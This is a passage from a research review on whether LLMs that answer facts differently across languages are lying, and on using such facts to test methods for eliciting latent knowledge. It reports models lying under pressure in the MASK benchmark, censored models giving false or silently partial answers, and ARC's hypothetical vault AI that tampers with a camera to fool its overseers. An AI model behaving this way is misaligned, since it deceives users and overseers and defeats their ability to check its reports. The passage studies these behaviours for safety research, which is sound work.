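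In their study of Moore's paradox, Zheng and colleagues also compared two standards for a proper assertion. On the belief norm, a speaker should assert only what she believes. On the evidence norm, it must be reasonable for her to believe what she asserts, and she must assert it at least partly for that reason. Someone at the edge of a glass skywalk might have read the inspection reports but still expect the glass to give way. The evidence norm would allow her to say that the skywalk is safe, but the belief norm would not.

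When the models chose what the imagined speaker, Robin, could say, they followed the belief norm and had her assert what she believed, even against her evidence. Their judgements also depended on whether she was vouching for her words. The worksheet setting made the paradoxical sentences much more acceptable, but it raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points with reasoning on and 15 with it off. For a paradoxical sentence whose first half she was not reading out, the setting lowered acceptance by 4 points with reasoning on and raised it by 10 with it off.

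A model that has a settled belief in Swahili that the answer is Toronto does not violate the belief norm by saying so. It does violate the evidence norm if that belief comes from a few poor Swahili texts while its weights hold much better information from English, but the violation is carelessness rather than lying.

### How the MASK test identifies a lie

A test for lying has to establish what a model believes before it can show that the model contradicted itself. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 test cases built for this purpose. Each has a proposition with a known truth value, such as a figure for the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4 percent. Each also has a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a request to write publicity for someone whom the truth would embarrass.

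The procedure has four steps:

1. The model responds to the pressure prompt, which gives its statement, *S*.
2. In the absence of pressure, it answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions about related details. Together these give its belief, *B*.
3. Another model reads every response and works out which value of the proposition it commits to, if any.
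4. A program compares the results. If *S* differs from *B*, the case is a lie. If *B* differs from the truth, the model is inaccurate, whether or not it lied.

If the neutral answers disagree with one another, the model has "no belief" about the proposition and cannot have lied about it. Evasive responses to the pressure prompt don't count as lies either. The main honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that contradicted itself on every neutral question would score a perfect 1. Ren and colleagues also compute a version that excludes cases without a consistent belief.

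They use the standard definition of lying, which requires an intent to make the listener believe the falsehood, but they build that intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it. They also test only explicit falsehoods, so a model that deceives by leaving things out passes.

Among the ten models with listed lie rates, Grok 2 lied most often (63 percent of cases) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (27 percent). Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. When the team later asked GPT-4o, outside the scenario, whether it had lied, its admissions matched the test's labels 84 percent of the time. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but not all newer ones do better. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reports scores of 55 out of 100 for Gemma 4 26B and 58 for Kimi K2.5 on the public part of the test, although GPT-5 did well.

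MASK's labels for single conversations are less reliable than its averages. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares the labels with the judgments of a model that read each whole conversation, and finds low agreement. The model often found lies in conversations that MASK labels honest, and when the researchers read such cases, they frequently agreed with the model. They consider the low agreement less serious when comparing how prone different models are to lying.

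### Belief in English, statement in Swahili

MASK doesn't specify what to do when belief and statement are in different languages. Suppose the model always names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Swahili, and we treat its Swahili answer as the statement. Whether MASK counts that answer as a lie then depends on the language of the neutral questions.

| Language of the neutral questions | Neutral answers | Swahili statement | Result under MASK's rules |
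|---|---|---|---|
| English | Ottawa every time | Toronto | Lie |
| Swahili | Toronto every time | Toronto | Honest but inaccurate |
| Both | Ottawa and Toronto | Toronto | No belief, so no lie |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows. If we ask in English, we assume that the English answer reveals what the model believes in any language, which is the uneven-access view. If we ask in Swahili, we assume that the model has separate beliefs in Swahili, and if we pool the languages, we treat the difference as a sign that it has no settled belief. So we can't use the test to find out which view is right, because we have to choose one before running it.

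The same difficulty affects *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which defines a model's "default belief" as what the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers check this by sampling five answers, and discard the question if the assistant gets it wrong. If they sampled in English, the Swahili answer "Toronto" would contradict the default belief and so count as a lie, but if they sampled in Swahili, they would discard the question.

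Random variation makes the mixed-language version of the test worse. In the earlier example, the model names Ottawa 90 percent of the time in English and 63 percent of the time in Swahili, so Ottawa is its most common answer in both. All three neutral English answers will be Ottawa about 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and the Swahili statement will be some other city 37 percent of the time. The test would record a lie in about 27 percent of runs, even with no pressure on the model.

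Running everything in Swahili would err in the other direction. The three neutral answers would agree only about 26 percent of the time, so the test could record a lie in at most that share of runs, compared with 73 percent in English, however the model behaved under pressure. The model would look more honest in Swahili because its answers there are less consistent.

A fairer test would keep the statement and the neutral questions in one language and measure how much pressure changes the answer. If the model says "Toronto" in Swahili 40 percent of the time with or without a reason to mislead, the error has nothing to do with dishonesty. If a scenario that rewards "Toronto" raises that to 80 percent, dishonesty could explain the increase. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a similar design, testing three models on the same factual questions in six languages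 and checking whether each answer is correct before and after pressure. All six are widely used languages, such as Spanish and Japanese, so the results can't settle the Swahili case.

### Political evasion

The case for calling a wrong answer dishonest is stronger when the model's behaviour depends on how sensitive the subject is rather than how difficult it is. If a model named every other capital correctly in Chinese but gave a vague answer about Taipei, poor Chinese would be a very unlikely explanation.

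Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models on requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Four come from Chinese companies, four from American companies, and two are small open-weight models. The 216 political requests cover 18 topics. For each topic, the team varied whether the user wanted to organise other people or only express an opinion, whether the user supported or opposed the government, and whether the setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government differed between settings.

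In English, the Chinese-developed models refused 86 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in other countries and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. Kimi gave a framework for organising a petition in Canadian cities, but for Chinese cities it withheld that help and pointed to official channels. American models also refused more often when the setting was China (23 percent, against none for other countries), so the pattern isn't unique to Chinese companies.

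The team then repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models. They report that 23 percent (22 percent in the appendix) of the answers to political requests in Chinese were deflections, compared with 2 percent in English. Under the coding rules, a deflection is a hedged reply that gives part of the help, while a reply that only points the user to official channels counts as a refusal. For requests in Chinese, counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap between Chinese and foreign settings from 18 to 32 points.

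The partial-help category is also hard to apply. Two AI reviewers labelled the 3,436 English responses as full help, partial help or refusal. They agreed closely on refusals, but one labelled 30 responses as partial help and the other labelled 383, and only five responses got that label from both. An adjudication step settled the disagreements for English but had not yet been done for Chinese, so some difference between the languages is believable, but the tenfold ratio is uncertain.

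Inability doesn't explain the refusals well. When Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese-developed models, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three complied. Those three were right 95 percent of the time in recognising criticism that didn't try to organise people, though the Chinese-developed models as a group had refused 42 percent of requests for such anti-government criticism in English. The companies also have an obvious possible motive, because Chinese rules require them to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. However, the team says its design can't show whether regulation, training data or general safety training caused the behaviour.

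None of this is lying in the strict sense. The requests were for help, not facts, so the model usually makes no statement that it disbelieves. An open refusal is candid, because users know that they haven't received what they asked for. Partial help is more troubling if the reply doesn't show that something is missing. Whether that is deception depends on whether keeping people from the truth counts as deceiving them, which is disputed.

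A clear case of lying would need a factual question. Suppose a model accurately describes a political event in English but denies in Chinese that it happened, although its Chinese is good enough to discuss comparable events elsewhere. This would be evidence that the model believes the event happened and that the denial has a purpose, though the purpose might belong to the company that trained the model. Censored models also appeal to researchers who test methods for drawing out what a model doesn't say, because it is often easy to confirm what these models know.

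### An internal verdict and a stated one

Researchers can also look for a gap between what a model represents internally and what it says, and measure whether it depends on language. Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, did this for the question of whether a maths problem can be solved, which has a definite answer. They took 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by removing or contradicting essential information, and translated all of them into French and Greek.

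They trained a linear probe on hidden states to predict whether the problem was solvable, and had another model judge which verdict the written reasoning conveyed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the probe's prediction matched that verdict. The last two models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers adapted to French and Greek.

| Model | English | French | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
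| Gemma 4 31B | 61.2 | 61.5 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.1 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.2 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| French-Alpaca 8B | 47.3 | 49.8 | not tested |
| Llama-Krikri 8B | 50.0 | not tested | 51.0 |

In five of the six models, answers agreed with the model's own probe slightly less in English than in the other languages, even though the models generally solved more problems in English and the probes worked best there. Llama 3.1 8B showed the reverse. If these gaps measured dishonesty, most of the models would be slightly less honest in their strongest language, the opposite of the Canada case.

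They probably don't measure dishonesty, though. The team trained the probe on the true answer, as a stand-in for what the model believes. With a perfect probe, the agreement rate would be the share of stated verdicts that were right. The measure therefore mixes honesty with competence, which MASK is designed to measure separately. With the ordinary prompt, both Qwen models were better at recognising unsolvable problems in Greek than in English, and that alone could lower their agreement in English.

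The prompt also matters far more than the language. The ordinary prompt told models to solve the problem step by step, so a model that tried to solve an unsolvable problem may only have been following instructions. When a second prompt allowed models to say that a problem had no solution, Gemma's agreement on unsolvable problems rose from 27 to 76 percent in English and from 29 to 79 percent in Greek. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues found that every model gained least in English. A Swahili question about Canada that calls for the name of a city may similarly discourage the model from saying that it doesn't know.

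### When answers should differ between languages

Some differences between languages aren't errors. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who has never skied but has learned about it from textbooks and videos. Nineteen percent of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski, compared with 68 percent of Japanese speakers. The pattern reversed for a person who gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, with no training. In that case, 79 percent of English speakers said that the person knows how to sing, compared with 17 percent of Japanese speakers.

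Mizumoto and colleagues conclude that the usual translations of "knows how" express different concepts, so "yes" in one language and "no" in the other can both be correct. Developers then have to choose whether a model should give the same answer in every language or answer as the speakers of each language would.

The team put such cases to four chatbots in 2024. ChatGPT and Claude 3 mostly answered no in both languages, while Copilot's answers mostly matched those of each language's speakers. ChatGPT and Copilot both ran on GPT-4o, so the team attributes the difference to how each company trained its product. Five or ten trials per case are enough to show that the products differed, but too few for precise rates. When the researchers pointed out that Copilot had answered differently in the two languages, it treated the difference as a mistake.

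This work is a useful warning against treating every gap between a model's internal state and its answer as dishonest. It suggests that a model with one shared internal concept could still answer differently in Japanese because it is following the norms of Japanese.

But the argument works only if "capital" and "mji mkuu" differ in meaning in a relevant way, and they don't. Swahili speakers call Dodoma the *mji mkuu* of Tanzania although Dar es Salaam is much bigger, so they don't use the phrase for the largest city, even though it literally means something like "main city". If a model also names Dodoma when asked in Swahili, it is using the phrase in the ordinary sense, and its answer of "Toronto" for Canada is wrong by its own usage.

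Some questions have different correct answers in different languages because they leave something unstated. "What is the most popular sport?" may reasonably get one answer in Japanese and another in English, since the listener assumes the question is about the speaker's country. "What is the capital of Canada?" names the country, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the language.

### Candour, incompetence and the developer

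One position is that a confident error in a language the model handles badly is a failure of candour, even if it isn't a lie. This is most convincing when the model is unsure. In the earlier uneven-access table, the model's credence in Swahili was 0.40 for Toronto and 0.30 for Ottawa. To express that doubt, it could say "possibly Toronto, but I'm not sure" instead of a flat "Toronto". With a credence of 0.85 for Toronto, as in the separate-beliefs table, the flat answer would be mistaken but candid.

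A speaker can be candid about its doubt only if it has some access to that doubt. If a model names four different cities over ten conversations, a researcher can see its uncertainty by comparing them, but the uncertainty doesn't appear in any single conversation. A practical check is to ask the model in each language how sure it is of its answers. If its stated confidence is 90 percent in both, but it is right 90 percent of the time in English and 50 percent in Swahili, it is overconfident in Swahili.

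Others would call the wrong answer simple incompetence. If a tourist with poor Swahili says that the bank is behind the market when it is in front, we correct him without blaming him. This view fits most of the evidence about divergent answers, which includes misread names, failed recall and random scatter. But people can hear that the tourist's Swahili is poor, so they know not to rely on him. A model can write fluent Swahili and still be unreliable on facts in that language, and its readers get no such warning. This makes the error more harmful, but it doesn't make it a lie.

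A third view places responsibility with the developer, since nobody doubts that a company has beliefs and intentions. If its own tests show that the model is much less accurate in Swahili, and it advertises Swahili support without mentioning this, the company is overclaiming, regardless of what the model believes. The differences between ChatGPT and Copilot suggest that developers influence how a model behaves across languages. MASK also suggests this, as Ren and colleagues think that high honesty scores come more from design decisions and later training than from a model's general ability. Developers can't foresee each wrong answer, but they can publish accuracy by language and train the model to express doubt where it is weak.

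This view seems the most useful in practice, since a developer can act on blame without settling what the model believes. But making a model more willing to admit doubt can also lead it to reject questions that have answers. In the solvability study, when the prompt allowed models to call a problem unsolvable, French-Alpaca did so most often in French and Llama-Krikri did so most often in Greek. Both also wrongly rejected many more solvable problems in those languages. A model trained to hedge in Swahili might stop giving the correct answer "Dodoma" as well as the wrong answer "Toronto".

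## Divergent answers as a test for eliciting latent knowledge

When a model's answer contradicts a fact it has stored, people who rely on the answer need another way to extract the fact. AI safety researchers call this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, where latent knowledge is what a model has stored but does not report. A model that names Ottawa as Canada's capital in English and Toronto in Swahili might be a convenient case for testing solutions, because anyone can check which answer is right.

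### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in December 2021, introduced the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video looks good to them. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must have represented the tampering somehow, since it correctly predicted what the camera would show afterwards. People would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

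One approach is to add a *reporter*, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and to train it on simple cases where people are sure what happened. Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers as long as the person is right. If a plan fools the person into thinking a missing diamond is safe, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

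ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. For example, the AI might track what is at each point in space but have no variable for "the diamond".

The two reporters can also give different answers about the capital of Canada. Suppose Swahili speakers label statements as true or false to train a reporter, and most of them think the capital is Toronto. A reporter that learned to copy them would answer Toronto even if the model had stored Ottawa.

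### Looking for truth without labels

Since human labels are a weak point, some researchers tried to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced the first well-known method, contrast-consistent search. It takes a question such as "Is Ottawa the capital of Canada?" and writes it out twice, once answered yes and once answered no. A probe turns the model's hidden state for each version into a probability that the version is true, *p*⁺ for yes and *p*⁻ for no. Training adjusts the probe to make this sum as small as possible over many questions:

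[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. The second term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.05, and one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.25.

The probe answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by showing them wrongly answered questions first. This made only one model's own answers much less accurate: UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The probe's accuracy on that model didn't fall.

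But many features besides truth satisfy the formula. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, some probe that reports only that feature gets the best possible score. For example, a probe could answer yes to every Swahili question and no to every English one. Its probabilities for yes and no would be 1 and 0 in Swahili and 0 and 1 in English, so it would score a perfect 0 without detecting anything about Canada.

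Experiments show that training can find such a probe, though the proof doesn't show that it will. Farquhar and colleagues randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts about film reviews. The unsupervised methods they tried then did no better than chance at telling good reviews from bad ones, and often sorted the prompts by the added word instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion.

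*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method. It traces the problem to an early step that removes the most prominent difference between the yes and no versions, on the assumption that the next most prominent one is knowledge. If the questions are in both English and Swahili, the next most prominent feature might well be the language. A researcher applying such a method to the Canada case would therefore be wise to train it in one language at a time.

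### Models trained to be wrong

To test whether a method elicits knowledge, researchers need cases where the model gives a false answer, they know the true one, and they have good evidence that the model knows it too. The vault example can't provide such cases, because people need the method there only if they can't check on the diamond themselves.

One solution is to train models to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. In the set about capitals, the models given Bob's name answer as if a region's largest city were its capital, which is very close to the error about Toronto.

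The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. They measured the share of the gap that a probe recovers,

(*s* − *s*_floor) / (*s*_ceiling − *s*_floor),

where *s* is the chance that the probe ranks a true case above a false one. The floor comes from a probe that learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling from one that learned the truth in Alice's prompts. On average the floor was 0.53, the ceiling 0.87 and the best probe's score 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54 percent when trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15 percent when trained on everything, which was how its inventors meant people to use it.

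In the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually still predicted the correct answers to Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes predicted Bob's wrong answers instead. If the model answers every training question truthfully, those questions can't show whether a probe has learned what is true or what the model will answer, much as the vault's training cases can't distinguish the two reporters.

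The set about capitals is one of the least informative. The models barely learned Bob's error, so the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, a gap too small for the recovery figures to be meaningful. The prompt also asks whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital, so a model that answers yes for the largest city could be correctly reporting Bob's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect that distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates will remain a problem for future unsupervised methods.

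In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a different kind of planted case, a model that hints at a secret word without stating it. Methods that only question the model and methods that examine its internals both recovered the word.

### Censored models

Planted behaviour may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method being tested, for example because the extra training changed only a small part of the model. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) therefore used models that withhold facts without researchers having planted that behaviour, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They occasionally answer correctly, which suggests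 that they store the facts.

The team generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects, had Qwen3 32B answer each one five times, and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used ten of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To list the facts that a good answer should contain, they collected 20 answers per question from GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't censor these subjects. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that came up at least three times and that another model confirmed. They then asked the censored models each question ten times and counted how many of the facts appeared in the answers.

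The elicitation methods changed the prompt, the hidden states or the weights, and none of them used material about the sensitive subjects. Almost all worked better than plain questioning. In the smaller of the two main models, ten plain answers yielded 26 percent of the facts. After the team trained it further on honest answers about unrelated subjects, ten answers yielded 73 percent. Since this training contained none of the facts, they must already have been in the weights. The best methods that needed no access to the weights also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed all the false answers.

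Detecting the false answers was easier. A censored model did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini when it judged its own answers, presented as another model's. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as the censored model's own judgments in the smaller model and worse in the larger one.

This test is more realistic than one that uses a quirky model, but it has two weaknesses. First, the list of facts comes from a different model, so Qwen3 may never have learned a fact that its answers omit. Second, some of the methods may simply undo the censorship training, since further training on ordinary chat data, with no emphasis on honesty, also made the answers more truthful.

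### What divergent facts add

| | Quirky models | Censored models | Facts that diverge by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the answer is wrong | Researchers trained the error in | The developer's training discourages the true answer | Ordinary training left the model worse at the fact in one language |
| Evidence that the model has the fact | Correct answers in the other context | Occasional correct answers | Steady correct answers in English |
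| How researchers know the truth | They wrote the questions | Another model supplies the facts | Any reference work |
| Reason to withhold the fact | None, apart from the training | Plausible | None |

Facts that a model gets right in English and wrong in Swahili share the main advantage of censored models as test cases, which is that nobody planted the failure. The truth about these facts is also much easier to establish than the truth about political history, and the model's English answers are direct evidence of which of them it knows. Bandarkar and colleagues have already used such inconsistency to locate knowledge in a model's weights.

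These facts also separate truth from probability. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worried that a truth probe might only detect text that the model finds probable. For plain sentences about which country a city is in, truth and probability have a correlation of 0.85 in Llama 2 70B. But in the Canada case, the model evidently finds "Toronto" the more probable ending to the Swahili sentence, so a probe that tracks probability should prefer Toronto, while one that tracks truth should prefer Ottawa.

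### Choosing the facts

The experiment would start with open-ended questions, since multiple-choice options make lucky guesses too easy. Researchers would ask each question in about ten English wordings and ten Swahili ones, several times each. They could then sort the facts as Romanou and colleagues sorted exam questions, into those the model gets right in both languages, only in English, only in Swahili, and in neither. The facts it gets right only in English would be the test cases, and the other three groups would supply training material and controls.

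The selected facts need a second round of questions because some may have been selected by chance. A model that answers a Swahili question correctly 63 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of scatter, gives three wrong answers in a row about 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such facts, about 50 would look like consistent failures after three attempts. Repeating the questions would remove nearly all of them.

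The next step is to remove questions that the model misreads. A fluent Swahili speaker should check each question, and the model should be able to translate it into correct English. The model should also answer correctly in Swahili after reading a Swahili passage that states the fact, which shows that it can understand the question and write the answer. These checks will exclude some facts that the model fails to retrieve because it doesn't recognise a name. This is a real loss, because Liu and colleagues found that names explain a good deal of the inconsistency between languages. But if the model doesn't know which country a question is about, the question is a poor test of whether a method can elicit what the model knows about that country.

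Strong models may yield few facts to test. Piratla and colleagues estimated that only 5 to 10 percent of questions show more than extra scatter in their answers across languages. At that rate, researchers would need to start with 2,000 to 4,000 questions to get 200 facts. Weaker models would supply more, but results from them might not carry over to strong models.

### Training the probe without the tested facts

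Researchers would train a probe on true and false statements about other subjects, leaving out every statement that mentions Canada, Ottawa or Toronto. The training set should include negated statements, because a probe trained without them may learn only which names are associated with each other, and Toronto is strongly associated with Canada. Marks and Tegmark, like Mallen and colleagues, had good results with a very simple probe, which takes the average hidden state for true statements, subtracts the average for false ones, and uses the difference as the direction of truth.

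Choosing the language of the training statements is harder. A probe trained only on English statements can't learn to predict the model's Swahili errors, because its training data contains no Swahili answers. But it may not work on Swahili at all. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) finds that hidden states for Swahili problems align less closely with the English hidden states than those for widely used languages do. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, trained probes to spot questions with a false premise, such as one asking when Google released ChatGPT. In Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 89 percent in English to 79 percent in Khmer, even at the layer where probes transferred best. Probes trained on Khmer transferred more evenly to other languages.

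*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* reports a similar result. Its probes trained on Hindi did better on mixed Hindi and English than those trained on English, for every model and position in the text. A probe trained on Swahili statements would therefore probably read Swahili better, but it might learn what the model answers in Swahili instead of what is true. It seems best to train one probe in each language and compare them at every layer.

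An alternative is to convert the Swahili hidden states into English ones before applying the English probe. Xiao and colleagues did this with a linear map fitted on translated pairs, which closed most of the gap between languages. The pairs must not include the tested facts. A useful check is to fit another linear map on mismatched pairs, which should not work.

### Applying it to Swahili

For each tested fact, the probe would score several Swahili sentences that differ only in the answer. "Mji mkuu wa Kanada ni Ottawa" has the right answer, and "Mji mkuu wa Kanada ni Toronto" has the one the model gives. Other versions could use Montreal, a plausible wrong answer, and Lima, an implausible one. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) similarly uses hard and random sets of candidates to separate precise knowledge from shallow cues. If the probe gives Lima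 a low score but scores Ottawa and Toronto about the same, it has detected only that the answer is a Canadian city.

The main result would be the share of facts for which the probe scores the right answer above the model's own wrong one. To interpret it, researchers need at least two baselines that don't use the probe. The first is the model's own output scores when it is asked in Swahili whether each sentence is true. Villuri and colleagues found that such scores could match a probe. The second is a classifier that sees only the words of the sentences. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows why this second baseline matters. A probe trained on "larger than" sentences judged "smaller than" sentences correctly 7 percent of the time in Llama 2 13B and 55 percent in Llama 2 70B. The word-only classifier scored 0, so the smaller model's probe did little better than one that had learned which numbers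 usually come first.

### Comparing with translation

The simplest alternative to the probe is to translate the Swahili question into English and have the model answer it. This will almost always work, because the test includes only facts that the model knows in English and questions that it can translate. If the aim is to get the right answer, the test is therefore too easy to require a probe.

Translation is less reliable outside such a selected set. Wang and colleagues found that translation lowered Llama 2's accuracy. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that models mostly process questions in the language in which they are asked, which limits their use of knowledge from other languages. Transfer worked well only when the languages of the question, the answer and the model's internal processing all matched.

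Researchers could make the test harder by not revealing which language the model knows a fact in. Half the facts could be ones it knows only in English and half ones it knows only in Swahili, perhaps about Tanzanian towns and politicians. Always translating the question into English would then fail on the Swahili half. A stronger baseline would be to ask in several languages and combine the answers, which *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found improved every model it tested. A probe that beat this baseline would be useful.

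### A model that lacks the fact

The probe might score Ottawa higher for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. For example, true answers may look more like the true statements in the training set. The best check is to repeat the whole experiment on a second model that is as similar as possible but never learned the facts.

The invented facts that Gaber and colleagues planted offer a way to build such a test. Researchers would train two models on the same text and add English documents about an invented country to only one model's training data. That model should name the country's capital in English but not in Swahili, although nobody trained it to fail in Swahili. The other model should fail in both languages. One drawback is that only small models are cheap enough to train twice. Another is that an invented country has no familiar wrong answer, as Toronto is for Canada's capital,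 so the wrong Swahili answers would probably be guesses.

For a large model, facts that it gets wrong in every language could replace the second model as a comparison. The match is less close, since such facts are usually rarer. If the probe ranks the right answer first for 65 percent of them, a similar figure on the English-only facts is little evidence that the probe recovers latent knowledge.

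The measure that Mallen and colleagues used can combine these numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the probe prefers the right answer for 96 percent of the facts in English, 70 percent in Swahili, and 45 percent in Swahili on the model that lacks the facts. With 45 percent as the floor, the probe has recovered (70 − 45) / (96 − 45), or 49 percent, of the possible gain. With 200 facts, the 70 percent would be uncertain by about six points either way.

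### Reading the results

| Swahili result, model with the fact | Swahili result, model without it | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers Ottawa | No preference | Information about Ottawa reaches the Swahili hidden states, and the model doesn't use it in its answer |
| Prefers Ottawa | Prefers Ottawa | The probe responds to something other than the model's knowledge |
| Prefers Toronto | No preference | The model has a separate Swahili belief, or the probe is predicting the model's answer |
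| Prefers Toronto | Prefers Toronto | The probe is detecting that Toronto goes with Canada |
| No preference | No preference | The Swahili states contain nothing usable, or the probe doesn't work in Swahili |

The uneven-access view predicts the first result. That result would still not prove that the two languages share one stored fact, because the model might have a weak Swahili copy of "Ottawa" that "Toronto" overrides. Researchers could check this by damaging the English fact, as in the earlier test for common storage, and rerunning the probe.

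When the probe favors Toronto and the other model shows no preference, comparing layers can help show whether the model believes this in Swahili or the probe is only tracking its answer. Mallen and colleagues found that probes track the model's answer mostly in later layers, so a preference for Toronto would be better evidence of a Swahili belief if it already appeared in the middle layers and extended to sentences about the parliament. If the probe favors neither city, researchers should check it on capitals that the model names correctly in Swahili, such as Dodoma. A probe that fails there is broken, so its result for Ottawa is not evidence about the model's beliefs.

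Each sentence contains the answer, so even a clear success would show only that the model recognises Ottawa as the correct answer. That would be enough in the vault example, where the question is whether the diamond is still there.

### Why success might not carry over

The most serious limit of this test is that the model isn't hiding anything. In the vault example, the system searches for plans that look good to people and may find ones that fool them. A question about Canada creates no such pressure, so a method that works on Swahili errors might fail on a model whose training rewards misleading people.

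A probe's failure on language errors might not carry over to censored models either. A censored model probably has to recognise what a question is about before it can avoid the answer, and it may even retrieve the fact. Many language errors seem to happen earlier than that, including most of those Lu and colleagues examined. A probe could miss all of those errors and still catch a model that retrieves the truth and then suppresses it.

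The test has a different problem if the model stores separate copies of a fact for each language. If its Swahili store contains only Toronto as Canada's capital, a method that reported Toronto in Swahili would describe that store accurately, but the test would count it as a failure. Researchers would need to decide beforehand whether they want to elicit what the model has anywhere in its weights or what guides it in the current conversation. The 2021 problem doesn't raise this question because it involves a single predictor with a single representation of the vault.

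The test also can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator when people know the answer. Both would report Ottawa, the direct translator because the model has stored it and the human simulator because an informed person would say it. To separate them, researchers would need to put the mistake in the training labels. They could label other countries with their largest city whenever it differs from the capital, then check whether the reporter still answers Ottawa. This would bring back some of the artificiality that divergent facts were meant to avoid.

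### The nearest published work

No published study appears to have run this test or proposed facts that diverge by language as a testbed for eliciting latent knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues came closest in their work on true and false claims, which examined how much of the gap between English and other languages comes from knowledge a model lacks and how much from knowledge it fails to express. By comparing probes with the models' own verdicts, they split the gap in ranking scores into 0.026 from information missing from the hidden states and 0.021 from information the output doesn't use.

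On claims held back from the fitting, their rotation of hidden states cut the share that the models judged correctly in English but wrongly in another language from 15.7 to 12.3 percent, so nearly four fifths of these errors remained. Some will involve facts that the hidden states don't contain, and others may be borderline claims that the models happened to misjudge in the other language.

The design differs from the proposed test in several ways. The models judged claims and did not have to recall anything. A claim counted as known if a model judged it correctly in English, which guessing achieves half the time. The controls tested the rotation, for instance by scrambling the translated pairs, but did not include a model that never learned the facts. Swahili was not among the eight languages, and the one with the least training text was probably Arabic, Polish or Turkish, which all have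 far more than Swahili.
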